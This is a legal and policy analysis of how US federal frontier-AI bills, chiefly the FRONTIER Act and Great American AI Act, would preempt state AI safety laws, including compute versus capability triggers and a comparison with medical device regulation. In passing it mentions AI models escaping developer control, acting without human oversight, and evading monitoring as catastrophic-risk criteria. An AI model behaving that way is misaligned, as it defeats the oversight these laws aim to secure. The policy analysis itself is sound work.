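The two cases are in some tension, since the tort law in *Kurns* also applied to many industries. But *Kurns* followed a long-standing precedent that defined the locomotive field very broadly, while in *Oneok* Congress had deliberately left part of the gas market to the states. The Great American AI Act is closer to the gas statute in *Oneok* because it expressly leaves deployment and general law to the states.

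Suppose section 121 were in force and a state attorney general sued a company for falsely presenting its chatbot as safe for children. Suppose the complaint also alleged that the chatbot was badly designed because it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

The claim that the company misled customers would be easier to defend against preemption because, under *Oneok*, a general ban on deceiving consumers aims at dishonest selling, not model training. The claim that the chatbot was badly designed would be closer to *Kurns*, but the draft would preserve it if it rested on common law or a general statute.

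The remedy could also be disputed. A fine or an order to correct misleading advertising would not change the model, but an order to retrain it would direct the company's development work. The company could argue that section 121 forbids such an order. The state would have a good answer, because the clause displaces a "law or regulation" that specifically regulates development, and a general consumer law does not become one when a judge applies it to an AI company.

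### Arguments for and against the line

In an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper, the sponsors wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". The state with the strictest training rules may therefore in effect set them for the whole country. A hospital that uses AI can much more easily follow its own state's rules. Separating development from deployment and use would put development, the most portable part of the industry, under one set of rules and leave states in charge of harms they can observe locally.

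Section 121 is also much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected 99–1 in July 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the moratorium would have covered AI systems and automated decisions as well as models.

Bullock agrees with part of the supporters' case. He considers the draft's federal safety rules the best yet proposed because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for developers' risk plans, which California has no realistic way to do. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that Bullock describes as cursory and general. Bullock would accept federal rules that replaced only the three state frontier laws. His main objection is that section 121 would also block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks harder to deny. He concludes that the draft as written would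 do more harm than good.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to separating development from deployment. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that companies deploying a model cannot change its training data or weights, so they cannot fix a model that discriminates or encourages self-harm. This is too sweeping, since filters and human review can prevent some harms without retraining. But ARI is right that these measures have limits. An employer may be able to block an offensive answer from a hiring tool, yet find it much harder to correct a slight bias spread across thousands of rankings. A state could tell the employer to stop using the tool, but under section 121 it could not legislate how the developer should train a fairer model.

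ARI also worries about evidence, because the developer's training records may be the only way to find out why a model caused harm. Section 121 would prevent a state from making developers keep or publish such records under a law written for AI training. A court should still be able to order a developer to hand over existing records in an ordinary lawsuit, because the rules of court procedure are laws of general applicability.

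The case for uniform rules is strongest for model A, where federal duties would replace state ones. It is weaker for model B, because the draft would remove state rules on B's development without replacing them with federal safety duties. Congress could avoid this by limiting section 121 to the development of frontier models, so that it preempted state rules only for models that meet the 10^26 trigger. States could then regulate B's training, but California could also keep enforcing AB 2013 against the startups and open-source developers that Trahan's office wanted to exempt.

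## The FRONTIER Act: a preemption clause that may reach further than the federal duties

Seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan moved its frontier safety rules into a separate bill and rewrote the preemption clause. They introduced that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill drops the June draft's bar on all state laws aimed at model development. Under section 9, states would lose control of what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them for it, and which incidents they must report.

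Bullock, who thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But section 9 still protects many developers that have no federal duties, and its wording leaves room for dispute about how much it protects a developer below the trigger.

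### Who has federal duties

The bill defines a frontier model much as SB 53 does, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later changes to the model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers have financial thresholds.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
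|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A transparency report for each new model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A published risk framework, an annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

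Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower tiers. A company that trained model A but had only $40 million in yearly revenue had no duties under the June draft, but would now have to provide transparency and incident reports. Model B is below the 10^26 threshold, so its developer would have no duties for that model at any level of revenue. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation, but that would not bring B under the law.

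Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that meets SB 53's figures for casualties or damage. The model must also give someone weapons help that is not available elsewhere, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The terms "frontier developer" and "frontier model" are important for preemption because section 9 relies on the same definition of catastrophic risk.

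### Licensed auditors, unlicensed models

The FRONTIER Act would license the independent verification organizations that assess very large developers, but it would not require a license to train or release a model. To obtain a license, an organization must show a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It then reports on its client at least every six months and judges whether the expected benefits of the client's models outweigh their catastrophic risk. It cannot forbid a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

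Registration is the closest thing in the bill to a license for developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it has paid a fee and filed a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts. The statement doesn't cover safety, and the bill gives officials no express power to refuse a complete one.

Federal officials would rule on a particular model only in an emergency. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington. An order could also cover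 models derived from the one it names.

As with the June draft, *Ray* would therefore do little to help a developer. The Secretary's inaction on model A would mean only that the Secretary had not declared an emergency.

### Three subjects closed to the states

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". The transparency area includes anything a developer discloses about how it manages catastrophic risks, how its models perform in tests for those risks, or model capabilities relevant to them. The auditing area includes any outside assessment of the developer's work on catastrophic risks and any requirement to obtain certification or other approval before release. The incident-reporting area includes a developer's reports to a government about "safety or security incidents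 involving an AI model", such as stolen weights or a loss of control, and other events relevant to a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

The auditing area would preempt the separate state safety review in case A, even if the state argued that its own agency is not a third party. The area covers assessment by any "person other than its developer", and the transparency area's phrase "any State, member of the public, or other person" implies that a state is a person.

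All three areas are about information, so a state could still regulate what A's developer does. For example, it could require the developer to encrypt the model's weights, or forbid the release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, as New York's legislature once voted to do. But it could not make the developer publish the tests behind a release decision or hire an auditor to check them. This division is odd because a ban burdens a developer far more than a disclosure rule does, and a state would struggle to enforce the ban without the information.

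A state ban might also run into conflict preemption. If the Secretary suspended a model and lifted the order after the developer fixed the fault, but a state court then kept the model off the market, the developer could argue that the state had undone a federal decision. The state would have a good answer, because the bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but does not place that limit on state officials. Lifting an order is also a finding only that the model no longer presents such a risk, which is much weaker than a finding that the model is safe.

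### Four kinds of law the states keep

Section 9(c) preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, laws on how deployers and users employ AI, laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI, and rules for how state governments buy and use AI.

In case C, malpractice law would survive as a general law, and the rule requiring a doctor's review would survive because it regulates the hospital's use of AI. Neither falls within a covered area anyway. A state law would be more vulnerable to preemption if it barred private hospitals from buying model A until an outside auditor had approved the model's training for catastrophic risk. The exception for deployment laws does not cover a law that imposes obligations on developers about training or evaluation. The state could still set the same condition for hospitals it runs itself, under the exception for its own purchases, and a state as large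 as California could obtain many audits that way.

The exception for minors has no similar limit. A state could require A's developer to train the model to respond safely to children, which the June draft would probably have prevented. It could also require a report whenever the model encouraged a child to self-harm.

A law that fits none of the four exceptions can survive, because section 9(b) displaces only laws within a covered area. For model B, the limits of those areas matter more than the exceptions.

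### Why the clause might reach below the trigger

Section 9(d) defines an artificial intelligence developer as an entity that builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI model, for its own use or anyone else's. The definition excludes only entities that are solely deployers, and it has no compute or revenue threshold. Model B's developer qualifies. So does a hospital that owns a small program for reading X-rays, because the bill uses a 2020 federal definition of AI that covers systems making predictions or recommendations.

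This protection helps B's developer only if the covered areas include models like B. The transparency and auditing areas both depend on the term "catastrophic risks", which the bill limits to frontier developers and frontier models. Because B took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it presents no catastrophic risk under the bill's definition, even if it can help someone make a pathogen. Both areas therefore cover only models that meet the compute threshold, although they refer throughout to "an AI model".

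The incident-reporting area is less clear. Its main phrase is "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The bill has a narrower term, "critical safety incident", which it ties to frontier models and uses for the federal reporting duty, but section 9 doesn't use that term. The drafters also wrote "catastrophic harm", which the bill never defines. Courts often presume that lawmakers who change their wording mean to change the meaning, and B's developer would argue that Congress did so here.

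The state could point to the area's heading, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", and to the example of stolen "model weights", because section 2 defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that section 9 matches preemption "to the governance functions the Act occupies". The Act occupies no such functions for model B.

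The broad reading would also threaten rules unrelated to frontier AI. For example, California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions. These companies build AI models, and a crash is a safety incident involving such a model. The exception for deployment laws might save the California rule, but a company that tests its own cars is both developer and deployer, so the outcome would be uncertain. In *Garcia*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not believe Congress had meant to stop schools from checking teaching certificates, and it would probably be just as skeptical here.

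The state could not count on a presumption that federal law does not preempt its health and safety laws. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court declined to apply a presumption against preemption to a statute with an express preemption clause, and looked to the clause's plain wording. The narrow reading is still better, but B's developer would have a serious argument for a broader one.

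### Two state laws for model B

Suppose a state passes two laws for any model that performs as well as A in tests, regardless of training compute. One requires the developer to publish a framework for managing the risk of mass casualties. The other requires the developer to tell the state attorney general within 72 hours if someone steals the model's weights. The narrow reading limits all three covered areas to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the broad reading extends the incident-reporting area to every AI model.

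| State law, as applied to model B | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Stands | Probably stands |
| Reports of stolen weights | Stands | Falls |

B's developer could also challenge the framework law. It might argue that if only frontier models can present catastrophic risk, the words "an AI model" in the transparency area have no effect, so the court should give "catastrophic risks" its everyday meaning there. But the Act expressly defines the term for all its provisions, and courts rarely set aside such a definition just because a phrase is loosely worded.

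The theft law is much more vulnerable to preemption. On the broad reading, B's developer is an artificial intelligence developer, the duty to report is a substantive obligation, and a theft is a security incident involving an AI model. The definition of "model weight" would not prevent preemption, because "including" introduces examples, and the general phrase before it already covers the theft.

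The bill contains no substitute for the displaced state rule. The federal reporting duty and the confidential channel for the public to report incidents to the Commerce Department both cover only frontier models. If a foreign government stole B, which is as capable as A, B's developer would have no duty under the Act or the state law to tell anyone.

The state could reduce the risk of preemption by requiring every company to report the theft of valuable software. Because that law would not target AI developers, it would not be preempted on either reading. Congress could also settle the question by replacing "an AI model" with "a frontier model" in the incident-reporting area.

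B's developer might also cite the sponsors' wish to spare small companies. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for letting smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". But Franklin was referring to federal rules, and the bill contains no finding that small developers should be exempt from state rules. The release also describes the uniform standard as one for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk", which fits the narrow reading.

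### What counts as a "new" obligation

Section 9(b) displaces only "new" obligations, and the bill does not define the word. "New" could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws" on frontier models. On this reading, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would remain in force, but states could not add to them. The status of Illinois's audit requirement is less clear, because the legislature adopted it in 2026 but no developer will face an audit before 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit obligation is new because it began after the federal law passed.

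This reading is hard to reconcile with what the sponsors have said. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names those three state laws as examples of the clause's targets, and all three were already law when the sponsors introduced the bill. If "new" meant "later", section 9 would not reach any of them. The words "adopt or enforce" also suggest that the clause reaches existing laws, though a ban on enforcement could apply just to laws that a state passes in defiance of it. A court might give the office's summary little weight, since in *Isla* the Supreme Court refused to treat Congress's unenacted wishes as law.

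"New" could instead mean additional to the federal duties. This reading gives the word a purpose and still lets the clause displace much of the three laws. Suppose a company trained model A, earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million developing AI over three years. Illinois treats it as a large developer and requires an annual outside audit. The FRONTIER Act does not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, so the Illinois audit would be a new obligation and would be preempted. If the company had spent $2 billion, federal law would also require an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. Illinois could then argue that its audit added nothing new, at least where the requirements matched.

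Under the same reading, every state obligation on model B's developer would be additional, because the FRONTIER Act gives that developer no duties. If the broad reading of the incident-reporting area were also correct, the clause would displace more state law for developers with no federal duties than for developers with some.

Some parts of the three state laws would survive on any of these readings. Whistleblower protections would, for instance, because they are not disclosures, audits or reports by a developer. State attorneys general would also keep the power the June draft gave them to enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

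The June draft's timing gap also remains. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to create the federal channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. In the same collection of endorsements, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill but asked the sponsors to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready. Section 9 also lacks the June draft's three-year expiry date. Nothing makes the section depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal disclosure requirements as a violation of free speech, the bar on state disclosure laws might remain.

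### The revised bill and two rival drafts

Trahan had proposed a revised FRONTIER Act by early December. Hashim and colleagues say it does not preempt stronger state laws, and they consider it the least prescriptive of the three serious frontier bills in Congress.

That would almost reverse the July clause. If "new" in the July text meant "additional", a state audit that went beyond the federal one would be vulnerable. Under the revision, the audit would survive because it demanded more. The revision would also remove most of the uncertainty about model B. If federal law still gave B's developer no duties, a state requirement to report stolen weights would be stronger than federal law on any reading. The remaining disputes would mostly concern model A, where a state might ask for the same information as the federal government in a different form.

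The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, stayed closer to the July text. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the draft would displace state rules on much the same three subjects: safety disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and companies' use of AI.

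The most important difference for model B is the trigger, which the Anthropic draft sets at 10^25 operations. Model B was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, so it would count as a frontier model, and federal duties would probably replace at least some of the state rules that its developer escaped. The gap would reappear for an equally capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if the override had no lower limit.

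For model A, the draft would leave the states with less power than the July bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which section 9 leaves alone, would then be at serious risk of preemption. The Commerce Department could not easily act in the states' place. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would have to petition a federal court and show that the danger was foreseeable and imminent.

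Hashim adds that the department would also have no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. This difference matters for preemption because a state that can no longer update its own rules must rely on federal officials to update the federal ones.

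Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language in Anthropic's draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he wrote that the draft preserved whistleblower laws and state common law on liability, and that it resolved ambiguities in favor of state powers. A similar rule for ambiguities in the FRONTIER Act would settle the dispute over B's stolen weights in the state's favor.

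Cimino also wanted the revision to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Evaluator standards fall within the FRONTIER Act's auditing area, so Anthropic's revised draft could leave more to the states on that point than the July bill. Mowshowitz's main objection would remain, because Anthropic has said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and he argues that the draft did not offer one.

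The Senate draft reported in September might displace more state law than either bill, but its negotiators, led by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text when Stan described it. The draft's duty of care would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Because that duty governs a developer's conduct, an override with the same scope would displace state safety standards, such as New York's original ban, as well as disclosure and audit rules.

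The Senate draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. If the final text set a capability threshold but no compute threshold, the same federal duties would apply to models A and B, and Congress would have to decide how officials should measure what a model can do.

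## Capability triggers, compared with medical device approval

A law aimed at advanced capabilities, like the Senate draft, would need a list of dangerous abilities, a test and a threshold for each, and someone to run the tests. These choices would also affect the states, because a model would enter the federal field only after a test showed that it had reached a threshold.

### From test to license

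No federal statute uses a capability trigger for AI, but most of what one would require already exists in practice. Congress or an agency would first choose which abilities trigger the licensing requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

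The agency would then need a test for each ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Suppose 50 people try with the model and 50 without. If 12 succeed with it and 5 without it, the success rate is 24% rather than 10%, a difference of 14 percentage points. With groups this small, the margin of error is also about 14 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points. If the threshold were 10 points, the experiment could not establish whether the model exceeded it. The statute would need a rule for such cases, and that rule could decide whether state or federal law governed the model.

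The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of ability has to get around the refusals. Better software tools and prompts raise scores too, so Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high levels of this support.

The agency could test a model before release, first using a version saved partway through training and then using the finished model before the developer used it internally. The developer would probably run the first tests, and government staff or outside evaluators would repeat them. If a model crossed a threshold, the developer could not release it until the agency had examined the related danger in depth and issued a license.

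### Measuring general ability

Congress could instead use a single measure of general ability. Kaplan discusses two candidates, pretraining loss and a capability index, in a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Neither was designing a license, but the weaknesses of these measures would matter even more in a statute.

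A lower loss means that a model predicts text better. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks. In Ho and colleagues' framework, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to many results gives each model a single value of C. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes how Anthropic adapted this method to track its own models.

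The two measures can rank models differently, as figures collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, while a trigger at an index score of 140 would have covered o3 but not GPT-4.5. Both models are too old for anyone to set a threshold at those levels now, but they show that the choice of measure can decide which models the states may regulate. Much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and pretraining loss does not measure that gain.

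Developers could also manipulate a loss threshold. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the same loss would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic.

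An index avoids some of these problems. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But a single score cannot show whether a model is dangerous because of its hacking ability or its knowledge of biology. Separate tests would be better for preemption because they would show which dangers Congress wanted federal officials to handle.

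### The voluntary reviews under the June 2026 order

The federal government already uses a capability threshold, though not to license models. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

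Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Officials have gone further than the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

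Even so, these reviews do not bar the states from regulating. Under *Garcia*, informal pressure from federal officials cannot preempt state law. Export controls do rest on a statute and might displace a state law that required a developer to serve foreign customers, but they are not a general scheme for regulating model safety.

The order's test covers only cyber capabilities. If Congress made it the trigger for a mandatory license, a model could need a license for its hacking ability without any federal official having to check whether it could help make a pathogen. A court that defined the field by what the agency reviews would limit it to cyber risk. California could then keep enforcing the parts of SB 53's framework duty that concern biological weapons and loss of control.

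### When a finding sets the boundary

A developer can usually work out before training which government will regulate its model if the trigger is compute, but if the trigger is capability, it may not know until the model is finished. A state rule on training would apply to model B during training, but might stop applying once a test showed that B needed a license. The statute would have to settle whether the state could still punish earlier violations. It should also keep state law in force until the agency makes its finding, because otherwise untested models would have no regulator, and delays at the agency would leave them unregulated for longer.

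Showing that a model is below a capability threshold may become harder. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns of a shortage of tests that can set an upper limit on what models can do. If the agency counted every doubtful model as above the threshold, weak tests would expand the federal field, even if the models were harmless.

A finding can also go out of date while the model's weights stay the same. Suppose B scores 40% on a hacking test with a threshold of 50%. Six months after B's release, another company publishes a tool that helps B plan attacks in stages, and B's score rises to 55%. A state might then lose the power to enforce a cybersecurity rule that had applied to B since its release. Congress could reduce the disruption by making each finding last until a scheduled retest, much as the SEC checks an adviser's size once a year.

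A fixed capability threshold does not drift as a compute threshold does, because it tracks the dangerous ability itself. But as models improved, more of them would cross it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The federal field could therefore expand quickly without another vote in Congress.

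This would give the agency considerable power over state law. Whether B can carry out a cyberattack is a factual question, and courts usually accept an agency's answer to such a question if the evidence supports it. In *Wyeth*, by contrast, the Supreme Court did not defer to the FDA's legal conclusion that federal law preempted state claims.

A state could hardly challenge evidence it was not allowed to see. The White House finalized the framework for its voluntary reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, and recommends adding federally funded research centers as outside assessors. Outside assessors would help catch mistakes, but a state would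 also need to know which risks the agency had reviewed and what it had concluded. Congress could require the agency to publish both without revealing the tests.

### Clearance and approval of medical devices

Before 1976, states did most of the regulation of new medical devices. Thousands of lawsuits followed infections and deaths linked to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and several states passed their own device laws, including California, which required approval before sale as early as 1970. Congress then created a federal system with three risk classes. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II powered wheelchairs, and Class III replacement heart valves. An express preemption clause bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

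Premarket approval, the strictest federal review, is for new Class III devices. But Congress let older devices stay on the market, and a new device can avoid premarket approval through 510(k) clearance if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one of them. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

*Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that had federal clearance but not approval. It failed about three years after Lora Lohr received it, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued the manufacturer under Florida law, and the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause did not bar her claims. Clearance reviews took an average of 20 hours, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Goodlin v. Medtronic, Inc.* (1999), and officials asked only whether the new device was equivalent to an old one, even if the old one was unsafe. Federal manufacturing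 and labeling rules also applied to the pacemaker, but they covered almost all devices and did not reflect a judgment about this one in particular.

The Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, a process that took an average of 1,200 hours, 60 times as long as clearance. Officials examined the device's design, manufacture and labeling, and weighed its benefits against its risks. After approval, the company needed the FDA's permission for changes affecting safety. The Court held, 8–1, that federal law displaced the Riegels' claims that the catheter was unsafe. The Court reasoned that approval had imposed federal requirements specific to that catheter, and that a verdict against its design would have added a state requirement.

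The pacemaker and the catheter were both Class III devices from the same company, so the risk class did not decide the cases. The hours spent on each review indicated how thorough it was, but what the officials examined mattered more. Ten federal testers working eight-hour days for a month could spend well over 1,200 hours testing a model's hacking ability and still learn nothing about its ability in biology.

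Both decisions interpreted an express preemption clause, but in *Wyeth*, which involved no such clause, the Court found no preemption. If a frontier licensing statute did not mention state law, a court might therefore refuse to give the license the same effect as premarket approval. *Ray* would support preemption under such a statute, but the device cases are more useful as a guide to what Congress could write.

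### Excluding the states one risk at a time

Congress could adapt the device clause to bar additional state safety requirements only for risks on which the agency had fully reviewed and approved a model. If a model crossed the threshold for hacking but not the one for biology, and the agency reviewed it only for hacking, the clause would still allow states to add safety requirements for biology. None of the federal bills discussed so far takes this approach.

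| Risk | Federal action on A and B | Additional state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Full review and approval | Falls |
| Biological weapons | Threshold test only | Stands |
| Harm to children | None | Stands |

The separate state safety review in case A would lose its hacking tests but could keep the rest. A state could also require B's developer to publish a plan for preventing biological misuse.

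*Lohr* suggests that scoring below the biology threshold does not amount to a federal finding of safety, though developers might argue that it does, because a test that decides whether a model needs a full review is closer to clearance than to approval. The answer might change if the agency then examined the model's biology capabilities thoroughly and concluded that no further rules were appropriate, as federal officials had done with tanker size in *Ray*.

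Frequent updates raise a similar question, because an agency might clear a new version of A after finding it similar to the approved one. Lohr's pacemaker resembled older devices that had never had a federal safety review. The case for preemption would be stronger for a new version of A, because it would resemble a model the agency had approved, provided the agency checked that further training had not added dangerous abilities.

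Congress would also have to decide whether injured people could still sue under state law. *Riegel* treats ordinary negligence and product liability law as state "requirements," so copying the device clause word for word would block many claims by people injured through A's or B's hacking. A savings clause could preserve those claims. The device statute also lets the FDA exempt some state requirements from preemption, and an AI agency with a similar power could keep a useful state test in force.

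Developers would object that, under this approach, A's developer would answer to one federal agency on hacking and to as many as fifty states on biology, although both abilities come from the same weights. If a state ordered the developer to retrain A to remove dangerous knowledge of biology, the retraining could change the model federal officials had approved. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted state-law claims against makers of generic drugs because they could not strengthen their warning labels without federal help. A's developer could make a similar argument if the license barred it from changing the weights without permission.

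Conflict preemption can block state orders of that kind without displacing every state rule on biology. A developer can publish a risk plan or report an incident without retraining its model. Device makers already work under mixed rules, since far more devices reach the market through clearance than through premarket approval. But *Lohr* was about lawsuits, and fifty sets of testing rules could cost a developer more than an occasional verdict. Congress could address that concern by letting developers request a full federal review of any risk, even one on which their model scored below the threshold. If the agency approved the model, A's developer would get a single national standard on biology. State rules would remain in force until then.

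## A frontier model trained below the compute trigger

Model B, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, has many real counterparts. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's further statement that many took "considerably less". The thread also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. These models would therefore fall below the threshold even under a statute that counts reinforcement learning.

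Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train and that several of its Opus models took less. If he is right, a license with a 10^26 trigger would cover those two models but not most of Anthropic's others.

### Who could regulate model B

If Congress creates such a license but gives the federal agency no power over smaller models, the agency cannot regulate B, however a court defines the preempted field. This is because preemption takes power from the states without giving any to an agency.

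States may regulate B if federal law preempts only the regulation of models above the trigger, or if it preempts no field and B's developer cannot show a conflict with federal law. If the preempted field is wider, covering either catastrophic risk from models of any size or all regulation of AI models, nobody may require B's developer to test whether the model helps with biological weapons.

Kaplan's figures make the two wider fields harder to defend. A court might believe that Congress was content to leave a few minor models without a safety regulator, but under either one the gap would include most of a leading developer's output for the year. B's developer could use the same figures to argue that Congress cannot have meant a frontier license to miss most frontier models, so its concern must extend below the trigger. Even if that is true, a wider field would keep state examiners away from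 B without requiring a federal examination.

The narrow field is hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's totals and that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. A state that relied on public estimates might have left many Claude models to a federal agency that had no authority over them.

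The problem is smaller in court. Preemption is normally a defense that the company has to prove, so a developer trying to escape a state law would have to show that its model was above the trigger, and thereby admit that the model needed a federal license.

### How dangerous abilities fall below the line

Better training methods carry a given ability below a fixed trigger. To measure how fast this happens, Ho and colleagues related each model's capability score to its training compute:

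capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much the capability score rises for each unit increase in ln(compute), and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of LLaMA models. Each family used a single training recipe, so differences within it came mainly from scale. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, ln(compute) would have to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is roughly 6, a developer needs about one-sixth as many operations as the year before to reach the same score.

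An ability that took 10^26 operations to train therefore takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The tenfold difference between models A and B equals about 15 months of progress.

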